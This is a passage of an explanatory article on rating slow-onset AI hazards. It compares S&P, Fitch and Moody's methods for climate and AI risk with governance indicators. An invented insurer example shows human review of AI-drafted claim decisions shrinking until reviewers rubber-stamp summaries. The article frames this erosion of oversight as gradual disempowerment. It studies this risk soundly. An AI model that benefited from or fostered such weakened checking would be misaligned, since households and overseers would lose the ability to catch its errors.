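# Rating slow-onset AI hazards that have no loss history

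## What is a rating, and why are slow-onset AI hazards hard to rate?

A rating is an opinion on relative risk that the rater places on a fixed, ordered scale and revises over time. The most familiar kind is the credit rating, an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. Investors have used credit ratings for more than a century. Some organisations have recently begun to grade AI developers on the danger that their systems pose to other people.

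Some of those dangers would be slow-onset hazards, which are sources of harm that grow over years with no single event marking their arrival. They are hard to rate because credit ratings get most of their practical meaning from counts of past failures, and these hazards leave nothing obvious to count.

### How an agency makes a credit rating

S&P, one of the three largest rating agencies, rates borrowers on a scale of letters. The scale runs from AAA, for borrowers with an "extremely strong" capacity to meet their commitments (S&P Global Ratings, 2025), down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC and CC to D, for borrowers in default. Each grade from AA to CCC can take a plus or minus sign, which makes twenty grades above default. A step between neighbouring grades is called a notch. The notch between BBB- and BB+ matters particularly because it separates "investment grade" from "speculative grade",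 and some investors may hold only investment-grade debt.

Analysts often organise their work with a scorecard, a fixed list of factors, each with a score and a weight. Suppose a scorecard gives half the weight to a company's debt burden, 30% to its size and 20% to the stability of its earnings. A company that scores 6, 4 and 5 on those factors gets 3.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 5.2, and a conversion table turns 5.2 into a provisional letter. The final letter is still a judgment. S&P Global Ratings says no formula combines the facets of creditworthiness, because their relative importance can vary by situation.

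A committee makes that judgment. KBRA, a New York rating agency, describes its procedure in *Unpublished Ratings*. It opens its methodologies to public comment before adopting them, and trained committee members vote on every rating. Analysts bring the committee reviews of management, legal documents, and data from the borrower and third parties. KBRA then monitors each rating and affirms, raises or lowers it at least once a year.

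Agencies also publish outlooks, which state whether a rating is likely to move and in which direction. An outlook can be positive, negative, stable, or "developing", which means the rating could move either way. S&P's outlooks generally look up to two years ahead for investment-grade borrowers and up to one year ahead for speculative ones. S&P keeps a separate list, called CreditWatch, for faster-moving matters such as a merger or a regulator's decision. These horizons are short compared with a hazard that takes a decade to build.

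### Where the letters get their meaning

S&P's definitions contain no probabilities. A BBB borrower has "adequate" capacity to pay, and a CCC borrower is "currently vulnerable". A lender would learn little from these descriptions without a record of defaults, so S&P keeps one. Each year, it groups the companies it rates by their grade on 1 January and counts how many default before the year ends. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) covers 1981 to 2024, and its yearly totals add up to 3,556 defaults. The averages below give more weight to years with more rated companies.

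| Grade | S&P's description of the borrower, in brief | Average one-year default rate, 1981–2024 | Lowest year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | Extremely strong capacity to pay | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | Very strong capacity | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| A | Strong, somewhat more sensitive to bad conditions | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| BBB | Adequate capacity | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.99% |
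| BB | Faces major ongoing uncertainties | 0.56% | 0.00% | 4.24% |
| B | Able to pay now, but more vulnerable than BB | 2.93% | 0.25% | 13.84% |
| CCC and below | Vulnerable now, dependent on good conditions | 26.12% | 0.00% | 49.46% |

From AA downward, the average default rate rises by a factor of 2.5 to 9 with each full letter grade. But the rate for any one letter varies widely from year to year. For example, 0.25% of B companies defaulted in 2007, compared with 13.84% in 1991. A letter therefore ranks a borrower against others, while the chance of default for that letter rises and falls with the economy.

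No company rated AAA at the start of a year defaulted within that year, but S&P Global puts the five-year default rate for AAA companies at 0.34%, because some lost that rating before the year in which they failed. The rating's long record with companies did not make it as reliable for structured finance, meaning securities built from pools of loans. S&P Global reports a five-year default rate of 3.49% for AAA structured finance, about ten times the corporate rate, and the mortgage securities that collapsed around 2008 account for much of the gap.

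The average default rates change as each new year of data is added. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) uses S&P's next edition, which runs through 2025, and gives five-year default rates of 0.41% for A- and 2.31% for BBB-. Verbal grades for an AI hazard are easy to write, but the thousands of observed outcomes needed to give them meaning do not exist.

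### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The vocabulary of disaster research works well for AI hazards. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the United Nations reference site PreventionWeb, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other assets where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability covers the characteristics that make them susceptible to the hazard's effects. Risk comes from the interaction of all three. A hurricane over open ocean is a hazard with almost no exposure. When it reaches a city, exposure is high, and the damage depends heavily on the city's sea walls, building codes and evacuation plans.

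Because that definition includes the word "process", it can cover slow change. UNDRR's *Disaster* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN's disaster-risk office, distinguishes disasters that emerge gradually from those that a quick or unexpected event sets off. The Platform on Disaster Displacement's *Key definitions* classifies hurricanes as sudden-onset and sea-level rise as slow-onset.

An insurer can count hurricane landfalls per decade, and each hurricane has a name, a landfall date and a damage total. Sea-level rise causes losses gradually, with no single event to count. It adds a little height to each storm surge, lets salt into wells, and eventually makes a coastal road too expensive to repair. Each of these losses also has a more immediate cause, so loss records will tend to show storms and maintenance bills instead of sea-level rise.

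Staupe-Delgado, a disaster researcher, sets out an argument that complicates this contrast. Hazards may have slow or rapid onsets, but every disaster develops gradually because it grows out of existing vulnerability. This is fairly encouraging for a rater, who can inspect this gradual development before anything has gone wrong.

### A slow-onset hazard in one office

Human oversight here means people's practical ability to see what AI systems do, judge it, and stop or reverse it. An invented example set in an ordinary workplace shows how that ability could erode.

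An insurer uses an AI system to draft decisions on claims for damage to homes. One of ten reviewers must approve each decision before it goes out, and together the reviewers work about 16,000 hours a year. In the first year the system drafts 32,000 decisions, which leaves half an hour for each, enough to open the file, look at the photographs and call the claimant if something seems odd. The drafts turn out to be good, so the company routes more claims through the system. By the fourth year there are 240,000 decisions and four minutes for each. The reviewers now read a summary, which the system also writes, and click "approve".

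Reviewers still formally approve every decision, but they now see a summary instead of the evidence. Those who joined in the third year have never settled a claim by hand, so they have little to judge a draft against. The company has also closed its manual claims desk, so if it switched the system off, no claims would be paid.

In disaster terms, the loss of effective checking is the hazard. Households whose claims pass through the system are exposed to it, and those that cannot afford a long appeal are the most vulnerable. Some researchers argue that many such handovers across an economy could add up to gradual disempowerment, a lasting loss of human influence.

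Four minutes may be a sensible time to spend checking if the system makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers did, and the error rate may well have fallen since the first year. Less checking becomes a problem if the system starts to make a new kind of mistake and nobody on the staff can recognise it or work without the system while someone fixes it. A rater would have to distinguish reviewers who have good reason to trust the system from reviewers who have lost the ability to check it or work without it, and both groups can produce the same approval statistics.

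### Why past experience gives so little help

A default has a date. S&P records one when a borrower fails to pay on time, files for bankruptcy, or, when in distress, gets its creditors to accept materially less than it originally promised. The last kind, called a distressed exchange, made up 59% of the defaults that S&P counted in 2024. Rating agencies have counted defaults for decades, but the definition still depends partly on convention, and including this one disputed category can nearly triple the default rate. In *America's corporate credit is at a tipping point*, Moody's puts the 2025 default rate in private credit (loans made largely by investment funds) at 1.6% without distressed exchanges and 4.7% with them.

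The insurer has no event like a missed payment to mark when oversight has been lost. One analyst might date the loss to when average review time drops below five minutes, and another to when reviewers miss half of the errors an auditor plants in the files. The two tests would probably give different years, and no authority has adopted either.

Having few companies to observe makes the problem worse. Suppose ten companies build the most capable AI systems, and each has the same yearly chance of a serious failure as a BBB company has of default, 0.14%. A rater would wait about seventy years, on average, for the first failure. At the B rate of 2.93%, the wait would still be more than three years, and one failure would be little evidence of which company was the riskiest. Counting workplaces that use AI, which are far more numerous, may not help much, because many of them may run on the same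 few models and a single flaw could reach thousands of offices at once. Observing a thousand offices without a failure may then provide little more information than observing a handful.

Using past frequencies also assumes that the next case will resemble the earlier ones. This holds fairly well for corporate debt, since a bond is still a promise to pay fixed sums on fixed dates, as it was in 1981. It holds poorly for AI because the systems change. By the fourth year, the insurer's staff will probably be approving drafts from a different system than the one they learned to check in the first, and two years without problems under the old model are weak evidence about its replacement.

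The delay between cause and harm also makes these hazards hard to rate. A household that receives a wrongly low settlement may not discover the error until a builder opens the wall, and a pattern across thousands of households may surface only in a lawsuit years later. By then the experienced reviewers have left. UNDRR's *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters* describes the same pattern in natural hazards. People often ignore these hazards while the effects build up, sometimes irreversibly, until they become emergencies. Because of the delay, a rater can go years without finding out that a rating was wrong. Credit raters also do worse over longer horizons. S&P measures how well its grades rank borrowers, with 100% being a perfect ordering, and its average score falls from about 83% at one year to 69% at seven.

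Finally, people respond to warnings. In *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, guidance for the UN's climate panel, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) point out that human decisions can change each of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If a poor rating leads the insurer to hire more reviewers and no harm follows, the rating will look wrong even though it may have been right. Reisinger and colleagues add that responses carry their own risks, because they may fail or cause damage elsewhere. For example, a rule that two people must approve every claim could easily fail if each assumes that the other has read the file.

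These difficulties prevent a rater from copying the credit agencies' method wholesale, but a graded opinion is still possible. The climate panel's definition of risk does not require a probability, though Reisinger and colleagues ask authors to convey the nature and degree of the uncertainty. A rating of oversight could meet that standard before loss counts exist, provided that nobody assumes its letter grades are backed by a record like S&P's default table.

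### Three different things to rate

People use "AI risk" to mean the credit risk of AI companies, the effect of AI on other borrowers, or the danger that AI companies pose to everyone else. A rating of one of these can badly mislead readers about another.

An AI company's credit risk is the chance that it will fail to repay its lenders, and ordinary credit ratings cover this. In *NVIDIA Corp. 'AA' Ratings Placed On CreditWatch*, S&P announced a review of the chipmaker's ability to pay its debts. In such a review, S&P would consider how customers use the chips only to the extent that it affected that ability.

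A credit rating assesses how likely a borrower is to repay its lenders, and AI can also change that likelihood for companies that have never built a model. A translation agency, for example, may default because its customers have switched to a chatbot. Moody's lists exposure to AI disruption among the factors that now separate stronger American borrowers from weaker ones, along with company size, sector and access to capital.

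A safety rating assesses the danger that an AI developer or system poses to others, or how well the developer manages that danger. The people at risk may not be lenders; in the insurer's case, they are the households with damaged homes.

Credit and safety can move in opposite directions. Cutting review time from thirty minutes to four saves the insurer a great deal in wages, which should help its credit in the short run, and the extra volume benefits the company that sells the system. Households bear the losses from any errors, and those losses would affect either company's credit rating only if they led to lawsuits, fines or lost customers on a scale that threatened repayment. Conversely, a cautious developer with heavy debts could have a strong safety rating and a speculative-grade credit rating.

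## How do credit rating agencies treat slow risks they cannot yet quantify?

Rating agencies faced this problem before AI, mostly because of climate change. Over a bond's life, which can be thirty years, warming or the laws meant to prevent it could ruin some borrowers. No default record shows how often that happens. S&P includes a slow risk in a rating only once its analysts can assess it well enough. Fitch has built a screening score that triggers closer analysis but does not itself change the rating. Fitch and Moody's have since applied similar tools to AI.

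### S&P's visibility rule

*Environmental, Social, And Governance Principles In Credit Ratings* (2021) applies to every borrower that S&P Global Ratings rates, including governments. Under these principles, a factor must pass two tests before it can influence a rating. It must be material, meaning large enough to affect S&P's view of the borrower's ability to pay. It must also have sufficient visibility, S&P's term for how well analysts can assess the likelihood or impact of a risk.

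Suppose a steelmaker has to pay a carbon tax that it cannot pass on to its customers. Analysts can include the cost in their financial forecasts because the tax has a rate and a start date. They leave out a carbon tax that a future government might adopt and a storm that might flood the steelworks, because they cannot say when either would come or how much it would cost. S&P may act early on a tax that lawmakers have agreed but not yet introduced, if it is highly certain to take effect.

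The rule does not exclude a risk just because it is far away. S&P's ratings have no fixed time horizon, although its financial forecasts extend only as far as analysts have a reasonably clear view. If the law requires a power company to close its main plant in 2038, analysts can account for the closure in the more qualitative parts of the rating, such as industry risk or the company's competitive position.

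When the timing and likelihood of a change are very uncertain, S&P typically keeps monitoring it without making a specific assumption. One of its examples is an unexpected, drastic change in technology. A sudden leap in AI would fit that description.

Even when analysts can see a risk, the rating may not change for a while, because ratings have what S&P calls headroom, or room for conditions to worsen before the grade changes. Suppose analysts would keep a company at BBB as long as its debt stayed below three times its annual earnings. If costs rise slowly and the ratio goes from 2.2 to 2.8, the rating stays the same. At 3.1, analysts lower it by one notch. Anyone watching only the rating would see years of stability and then a sudden drop, even though the company had declined steadily.

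S&P uses "visibility" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. At the home insurer in the earlier example, anyone with access to the computer logs could watch review times fall. But the risk still has low visibility, because nobody can say how likely a serious new kind of error is to get past the reviewers, or what it would cost.

S&P says a factor can also become more visible when companies publish more about their risks, so a company that publishes nothing may keep a slow risk out of its rating for longer. S&P partly addresses this by including transparency among its governance factors, where silence could count against a company. The same loophole would matter much more for a safety rating, which would rely heavily on what developers reveal about their own systems.

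### Five steps from a megatrend to a rating

*Assessing How Megatrends May Influence Credit Ratings* (Guadagnuolo, Lemos-Stein and Wright, 2024) explains how S&P applies this thinking to "megatrends", large global shifts that gradually and often unpredictably reshape economies, such as climate change, ageing populations and disruptive technologies like AI. The paper uses climate change as its worked example and shows the process most clearly for cement makers.

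1. **Magnitude.** Analysts estimate how large the effects could be, regardless of when they might arrive. Magnitude is severity multiplied by likelihood. S&P considers the magnitude of climate change high.
2. **Transmission channels.** Analysts look for the routes by which the trend could reach the things they already score, such as revenue, costs or access to funding. Making cement releases a lot of carbon dioxide, so a price on carbon raises a cement maker's costs.
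3. **Scenarios.** For the most exposed industries and regions, analysts define plausible futures. A simple one changes a single number, such as the carbon price. A complex one changes the wider economy too.
4. **Analysis.** Analysts run the scenarios. For cement and other industries that are hard to clean up, S&P concluded that some companies could meet their interim targets for 2030 to 2035, but that uneven regulation made the years after 2030 much less certain.
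5. **Rating impact.** Analysts work out which borrowers might see their ratings change, by how much and when. S&P tested European cement companies against different carbon prices, because Europe is likelier than other regions to tighten its rules. This step also takes account of what each company could do to protect itself.

Step one requires a likelihood, which is hard to estimate for a hazard without a loss history. S&P relies on the judgment of committees, which meet each quarter to rank the main risks and describe how things could go worse than expected. Multiplying severity by likelihood can also hide differences that matter. A 1% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 2 both have a magnitude of 1. A lender with hundreds of loans may reasonably give them equal weight because its losses will roughly average out, but a society facing a loss it cannot reverse should not treat them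 alike.

The first two steps place each trend on a grid according to its magnitude and the clarity of its transmission channels, meaning how well analysts understand the way it would affect a borrower's finances.

| | Low clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|
| **High magnitude** | S&P may run scenarios | Rating or outlook may change |
| **Low magnitude** | No effect on the rating, and monitoring continues | S&P may run scenarios |

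For most borrowers, S&P puts climate change in the top left. It divides climate risk into two kinds. Transition risk comes from the move away from fossil fuels, through new laws, technologies and customer habits. Physical risk comes from storms, floods, heat and rising seas. S&P considers clarity low for both.

This helps explain why climate change has affected so few ratings. Governments promised in the 2015 Paris Agreement to limit warming, but Guadagnuolo and colleagues point out that global emissions kept rising afterwards. In most industries, the promises had not led to rules that hurt companies' finances, so analysts had no reason to lower ratings. By S&P's count, environmental, social and governance factors drove 13% of its rating actions on companies and infrastructure from April 2020 to the end of 2023, and climate was only part of that.

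Oil and gas was an exception. In January 2021, S&P raised its assessment of the industry's risk from "intermediate" to "moderately high", which hurt some companies' ratings. S&P had decided that the energy transition would make prices more volatile and weaken profits. The potential damage had been large for years, but S&P acted only once analysts could describe how it would reach a company's balance sheet.

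Physical climate risk has had even less effect on ratings. S&P tested major airports against several climate scenarios and found that, under the most extreme one, airports in Asia-Pacific would face the worst heat waves by 2050 and American airports would be among the most exposed to flooding. An airport could pay for better defences, but it might have to borrow heavily. Agencies can publish findings like these and go a long time without changing any ratings because of them.

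AI would probably start in the same top-left cell for many borrowers. It could clearly do a lot of damage to some of them, but for a typical hospital or railway it is hard to say which line of the accounts it would affect first.

### Fitch's climate screening score

Fitch Ratings' discussion paper *Climate Vulnerability in Corporate Ratings* (2023) proposed a trial of a different approach. Fitch gives each type of business a Climate Vulnerability Score from 0 to 100 for every fifth year from 2025 to 2050. Five points on the scale have written definitions.

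| Score | What climate factors do to the company's credit | Likely effect on the rating if the company does not adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Neutral or positive | No downward pressure |
| 30 | No material effect expected, though some adaptation may be necessary | None in the vast majority of cases |
| 50 | Present challenges and may weaken it | One notch at most, in most cases |
| 70 | Present significant challenges and will probably weaken it | High probability of losing several notches |
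| 90 | Threaten the company's existence | Possible fall of several whole letter grades, with a high risk of default |

The right-hand column describes a typical company rated in the middle of investment grade under one scenario, in which governments act quickly against climate change from the mid-2020s and keep warming to 2°C. The scenario comes from the Inevitable Policy Response, a project that the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment commissioned. It covers eight policy levers, including carbon prices and the closure of coal plants, and draws partly on a survey of more than 200 national experts on climate policy.

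Fitch does not call this scenario its base case, and the paper gives it no probability. Analysts can still rank companies by how badly each would do if they all faced it, much as an engineer can rank bridges by the flood each would survive without knowing when a flood will come. However, the ranking holds only for that scenario. Fitch's corporate scores leave out physical damage, so a chain of seaside hotels could score well even if its buildings are likely to flood.

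A company's own score is the average of the scores for its lines of business, weighted by how much revenue each brought in during the last full financial year. In Fitch's list for 2035, oil production scores 60 and the transport of oil and other liquids scores 50. An invented company that earns 60% of its revenue from oil production and 40% from liquids transport would therefore score:

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 36 + 20 = 56

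Fitch proposed a cut-off score of 45 for 2035, so the company, with a score of 56, would get a closer review. The rating committee would consider the company's strategy, size, range of businesses and local regulations, then decide whether climate risk should affect the rating. Fitch would publish the reasoning even if the rating did not change.

Fitch chose 2035 as its test year because it was far enough off for many industries to feel material effects, but near enough for policies and technologies to remain fairly predictable and for companies to be specific about their plans. It expected to move the test year later as time passed. Fitch chose a cut-off of 45 because it saw a material risk, at that level, of a rating action in or before the year in question. It also set the cut-off to catch the industries where its analysts already thought the transition would matter. That is practical,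 but it means the screen is unlikely to flag industries the analysts had not already identified.

Twenty of the more than 120 types of business reached the cut-off score of 45 by 2035. Coal-fired power stations scored 90 in North America and 65 in Asia-Pacific, because Fitch expected Asian countries to keep opening coal plants into the 2040s. Car makers scored 50, cement producers 48 and aircraft makers 45.

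Averaging can also hide a serious problem. Suppose a hypothetical company gets 40% of its revenue from coal-fired power in Europe, which scores 85, and the rest from a business that scores 10. Its average is 34 + 6 = 40, so it is not reviewed, although it could lose 40% of its revenue. The score also depends on last year's revenue, so two companies with the same revenue mix score the same even if one plans to leave oil and the other plans to double its drilling. Fitch considers such plans only in the review.

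According to the paper, the new approach was not expected to change any ratings. Fitch's rules already required analysts to consider climate risk, and the screen was meant to ensure they did so consistently.

### What Fitch found when it tested for AI

Earlier in 2026, Fitch reviewed two risks that AI poses to companies, according to TechNode Global. The first was disruption, in which AI lets competitors offer a cheaper substitute for what a company sells. The second was overinvestment, in which companies spend too much on AI infrastructure and earn too little from it. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to spend about $650 billion on such infrastructure in 2026, nearly as much as they had spent from 2020 to 2024. Fitch thought software, services and media were most exposed to disruption. It expected AI to cause no near-term rating changes in most industries.

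In October, Fitch published a stress test that closely resembles its climate work. Beinsure's *AI Could Trigger Rating Downgrades in High-Risk Sectors, Insurance Insulated* (2026) describes three adverse scenarios over five years. In the first, AI weakens established companies faster than they can adapt. In the second, AI earns less than investors hoped and funding for new infrastructure runs out. In the third, loans to AI-exposed companies and investments in them lose value. Fitch gave each scenario a probability of 10% to 20%, which its climate paper had not done.

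Fitch tested 107 types of business. About 86% scored 40 or below, and 14 scored 60 or 80. *AI poses moderate disruption risk to wealth managers and retail banks* (Randall, 2026) gives further scores for finance.

| Score | Possible effect on the rating in an adverse scenario | Businesses with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Limited | Insurers, corporate and investment banks |
| 40 | Negative outlook, possibly a one-notch downgrade | Retail banks, private banks, wealth managers |
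| 60 | A downgrade of one or more notches | Insurance brokers, IT services, cybersecurity and IT operations |
| 80 | A downgrade of one or more notches, with greater pressure | Business process outsourcing, outsourced production services |

Fitch then scored individual borrowers. Asianet Newsable's *One in Ten Companies Face Credit Risks in Fitch Ratings AI Study* reports that about 400 of nearly 3,500 scored 40 or more, and just over 100 scored 50 or more. About half of the software companies scored at least 60. All 23 operators of data centres for training AI also scored at least 60; they depend on a few large customers and own buildings that are hard to repurpose. In North America, 24% of borrowers scored 40 or more, compared with 6% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

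Fitch changed no ratings, saying that existing ratings already reflected these risks and that most companies could manage them. Simple arithmetic makes this decision easier to understand. If a scenario has a 15% chance of happening and would lower a company's rating by one notch, the expected downgrade is 0.15 of a notch, too little to move a rating that changes only in whole notches. Committees do not calculate ratings this way, but any rater who weighs a scenario by its probability will tend to reach the same result.

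The five-year window also affects how large the risk looks. If the scenario had a 15% chance of happening in each five-year period, independently of the other periods, the chance of it happening at least once in twenty years would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. A risk that looks remote to someone holding a five-year bond would be close to even for someone with a twenty-year interest in the company. The chance might not stay constant, but for a hazard that builds up over time, it would more likely rise.

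### Moody's scenarios and heatmap

In September 2025, Moody's began by setting out three ways AI could develop by 2030. BasisPoint Insight's *Moody's Warns AI Could Redefine Sovereign and Corporate Credit by 2030* (2025) summarises them.

- In the first, with a probability of 40%, AI models stop making significant progress after 2025. Companies still adopt them, mostly for routine work such as compliance reports and customer queries.
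- In the second, with a probability of 50%, progress continues steadily. By 2030, AI carries out long tasks of many steps with little human oversight.
- In the third, with a probability of 10%, developers create artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Moody's uses the term for systems that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

The second scenario matters most for human oversight. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Rewrite Rules of Business and Credit Markets, Moody's Says* reports that people in this scenario would mainly supervise AI and do little of the work themselves, and that companies would come to depend on a handful of AI suppliers. This would extend the situation in the insurer's office to the whole economy. Moody's considered this scenario the most likely of the three, but because its analysts were studying credit, they treated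 it mainly as higher productivity with some added dependence.

Moody's then produced a heatmap of how AI could affect each industry's credit up to 2030. As Moody's explains in *Pace of AI advances, regional disparities will steer credit trends across industries*, the heatmap uses only the two most likely scenarios. This excludes AGI, although Moody's had said that its consequences, including mass unemployment and lower tax revenue for governments, were "too significant to ignore". The omission is defensible, because rating each industry's exposure to AGI would not be informative if nobody can say which industries would survive it. Still, readers who see only the heatmap will miss the scenario that would hurt borrowers most.

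Moody's expects little change by 2030 in its two scenarios for utilities, drug makers, oil and gas companies and heavy manufacturers, whose investment and research take many years. The companies most at risk, according to Moody's Ratings' *2026 AI Outlook* (2025), are medium-sized and short of cash, rely on routine office work, run old computer systems, and sell in markets where AI is pushing prices down.

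Moody's and Fitch give different impressions of business process outsourcing, in which one company does another's paperwork or answers its phones. Moody's lists it among the industries with the most to gain from AI, but Fitch scored it 80, its highest published level of danger in the stress test. Both could be right, because an outsourcing company that replaces most of its staff with AI may earn a great deal until its clients realise they can buy the same AI themselves. Fitch also looked only for harm, whereas Moody's considered gains as well.

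### Where does the 10% come from?

An estimated 10% chance of AGI by 2030 cannot be based on past cases, because there are none. It has to come from someone's judgment, a model, or a survey of other people's judgments. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Moody's thought AGI would require breakthroughs in self-improvement, long-term planning and reasoning across different fields. These qualitative grounds suggest AGI was some way off in 2025, but they don't give a particular reason to choose 10% over 5% or 25%.

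Moody's 10% probability for AGI is also out of date. Moody's gave 40% to its first scenario, in which AI progress stalls after 2025, but progress did not stall. If the other two scenarios keep their relative odds, the probability of AGI rises to 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. Even that is probably too low by Moody's own logic, because fast progress supports the AGI scenario more than the steady-improvement one. By late 2026, AI agents were already completing long software tasks with little supervision, which Moody's had described as happening in 2030.

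Moody's itself has given a higher number for a similar question. El Balad, an Arabic-language news site, reports in an article on banks' dependence on Silicon Valley that Moody's sees a 20% chance that AI will be able to do the work of a competent mid-level employee by 2030. The two estimates define AI's capabilities differently, so the higher number doesn't show that Moody's doubled its estimate. Matching a competent mid-level employee may be easier than matching or beating people across a broad range of intellectual work, which would justify a higher probability.

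The same caution applies to comparing Moody's with other forecasters, which is useful only if the forecasts share a definition of AGI and a deadline. Forecasters who define AGI loosely will tend to expect it sooner, even if they agree with Moody's about what AI will be able to do in any given year.

The probability given to a scenario also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possible futures, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the alternatives. *The Economic Outlook* (Zandi, 2026) presents three scenarios from Moody's Analytics, a separate division from the one that issues ratings. In the first, AI disappoints investors (25%). In the second, it causes heavy job losses and a recession (20%), and in the third it brings broad prosperity (10%). AI advances quickly in the last two, which have a combined probability of 30%. Neither mentions AGI, so this figure does not contradict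 the 10% given for AGI.

*Credit Rating Firm Says the Economy Is About to Be Obliterated* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, thinks AI is all but certain to upend the economy and wipe out white-collar jobs. The day after that report appeared, Fitch published its estimate of 10% to 20% for a disruption scenario. The two agencies were describing somewhat different events, but their views are still very far apart.

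### Late or noisy?

An agency that counts a risk only once it is visible will tend to act late on slow hazards. More than five years passed between the Paris Agreement and S&P's reassessment of oil and gas. In that time, a company could have built a refinery with borrowed money and received a rating that left out a risk that was already large.

Agencies have a good reason not to adjust ratings for risks they cannot quantify. Fitch Ratings limits its detailed forecasts to three to five years because longer ones are less certain and therefore much less useful. Ratings are meant to distinguish between borrowers, and guesses would make them less reliable for that purpose. If an agency let each analyst move a rating by up to two notches for AI, on instinct, two companies with identical finances that both deserved BBB could end up at A- and BB+. The second would lose its investment grade, and some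 investors would have to sell its bonds, only because its analyst was more pessimistic. The gap between Fitch and Egan-Jones suggests that opinions about AI do differ that much.

The record on climate change also supports the agencies. A rater that downgraded every polluting industry in 2016, expecting governments to keep their Paris Agreement promises, would have been wrong about most of those industries for years, because emissions kept rising and most of the companies kept making money. Investors might well have stopped listening before the warnings came true.

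For lenders, then, some delay in changing a rating is probably worth accepting. Most of them can sell a bond or decline to renew a loan when the outlook worsens, and many will have their money back before a slow hazard arrives. A household whose claim the insurer's system wrongly rejects has no similar way to limit its loss. And if the rating falls only after the experienced staff have left, the company learns of the problem when it can no longer easily fix it. The case for waiting is therefore much weaker for a safety rating than for a credit rating.

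Fitch's separate score is a reasonable compromise between the two errors. It lets an agency publish an early concern without claiming to know enough to change the rating. But a company can ignore the score, because a score of 56 leads only to a review and a paragraph in a report, while a downgrade can raise the company's interest bill. Fitch expected its climate screen to change no ratings, and its AI stress test changed none. The ratings may already have reflected these risks, as Fitch believes, or a committee that has just confirmed a rating may be reluctant to overturn it because of a scenario that may never happen. Future downgrades will provide some evidence. If the ratings already reflected the AI risk, companies that scored 50 or more on AI should not be downgraded more often than others with the same rating.

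## How have raters scored the gradual decline of institutions?

Rating agencies have kept most climate risk out of their ratings, but they directly count the quality of a country's institutions in its government's credit rating, called a sovereign rating. In 2023, Fitch cited declining governance as one of its reasons for downgrading the United States.

Institutions can weaken much as oversight did in the insurer's office. A government may appoint loyal judges one at a time while its friends buy the critical newspapers, and elections still take place on schedule. Observers can disagree for years about whether anything is wrong, but economists and political scientists have scored such changes every year for decades, so their work is the closest precedent for rating a slow-onset AI hazard.

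### Governance in a sovereign rating

Fitch begins a sovereign rating with a statistical model of 18 variables, which produces a provisional grade. A committee can then raise or lower the grade by whole notches to account for matters that the model does not capture well. In Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Affirms Serbia at 'BB+'; Outlook Positive* (2026), for example, the model put Serbia at BBB-. The committee lowered this by one notch to BB+, just below investment grade, mainly because of domestic political uncertainty.

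The variable with the most weight in Fitch's model comes from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which the World Bank publishes each year. Citi put the variable's weight at 19.8% in the 2019 model, compared with an average of 5.56% per variable, and it still had the most weight in 2026. Because the model scores how good institutions are now, it can reflect their decline without a forecast of when they will fail, even though S&P's visibility rule might seem to exclude anything so vague.

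### Pooling 35 imperfect sources

The World Bank scores six aspects of governance: citizens' voice and the government's accountability to them, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law, and control of corruption. It relies on perceptions because bribes rarely leave written records, and a law that guarantees fair trials does not show whether trials are fair. The Bank combines 35 sources: 14 surveys of households and firms, and 21 expert assessments (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*).

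The Bank's statisticians treat each source as a noisy reading of an unobserved true level. They convert the readings to a common scale, on which the average country scores about 0 and most countries fall between −2.5 and 2.5. They give more weight to sources with smaller typical errors. If a source's typical error is σ, its weight is 1/σ² divided by 1 plus the sum of 1/σ² for all the sources. The 1 represents the starting assumption that a country is average, so a country with little evidence gets a score closer to 0.

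Suppose a household survey with a typical error of 1 scores a country's courts at −0.6, and an expert assessment with a typical error of 0.5 scores them at −1.2. The values of 1/σ² are 1 and 4, so the weights are 1/6 and 4/6:

(1/6 × −0.6) + (4/6 × −1.2) = −0.1 − 0.8 = −0.9

The standard error of this estimate is 1/√6, or about 0.41. The Bank publishes a 90% margin of 1.64 standard errors, or 0.67, so the courts' true score probably lies between −1.57 and −0.23. A third source as precise as the expert assessment would cut the margin to 0.52.

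That improvement is real only if the third source's errors are independent of the others'. If both groups of experts read the same newspapers, the published margin shrinks even though the added source provides little new information. Jiang and colleagues recalculated the scores 35 times, leaving out a different source each time, and the results barely changed, so no single source dominates. However, this test could not detect an error that most of the sources share.

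One of the more heavily weighted sources, S&P Global's Country Risk Scores, comes from a sister company of one of Fitch's competitors, so Fitch's rating of a country depends slightly on that company's opinion.

Governments with low ratings have complained about how raters score governance. India's finance ministry argued, in a paper covered by Invezz's *The sovereign pays back* (2023), that ratings give too much weight to perceived governance and too little to hard facts, such as the years since a country last defaulted. India would benefit from a higher rating, but it has a point, because perceptions of corruption do not directly measure whether a government will repay its lenders.

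### Levels are easier to score than changes

Until December 2025, the World Bank's method set the world average to zero every year. If courts had weakened by the same amount in every country, no country's score would have changed. The revised method lets the average move and adds a scale from 0 to 100 with fixed ends. A rater of AI developers could easily make the same mistake by grading them only against each other. The ranking would look normal even if oversight were weakening at all of them.

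Margins of error make it harder to detect changes within a country than differences between countries. In 2024, the margins did not overlap for more than 60% of all pairs of countries. But when Jiang and colleagues compared each country's 2024 score with its 2004 score, only about 7% of countries had clearly improved and 6% had clearly declined. Most countries change slowly relative to how much they differ from one another. A rater can therefore be good at ranking institutions and still be unable to tell whether a particular one is getting worse, which is the main question for a slow-onset hazard.

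### Fitch's downgrade of the United States

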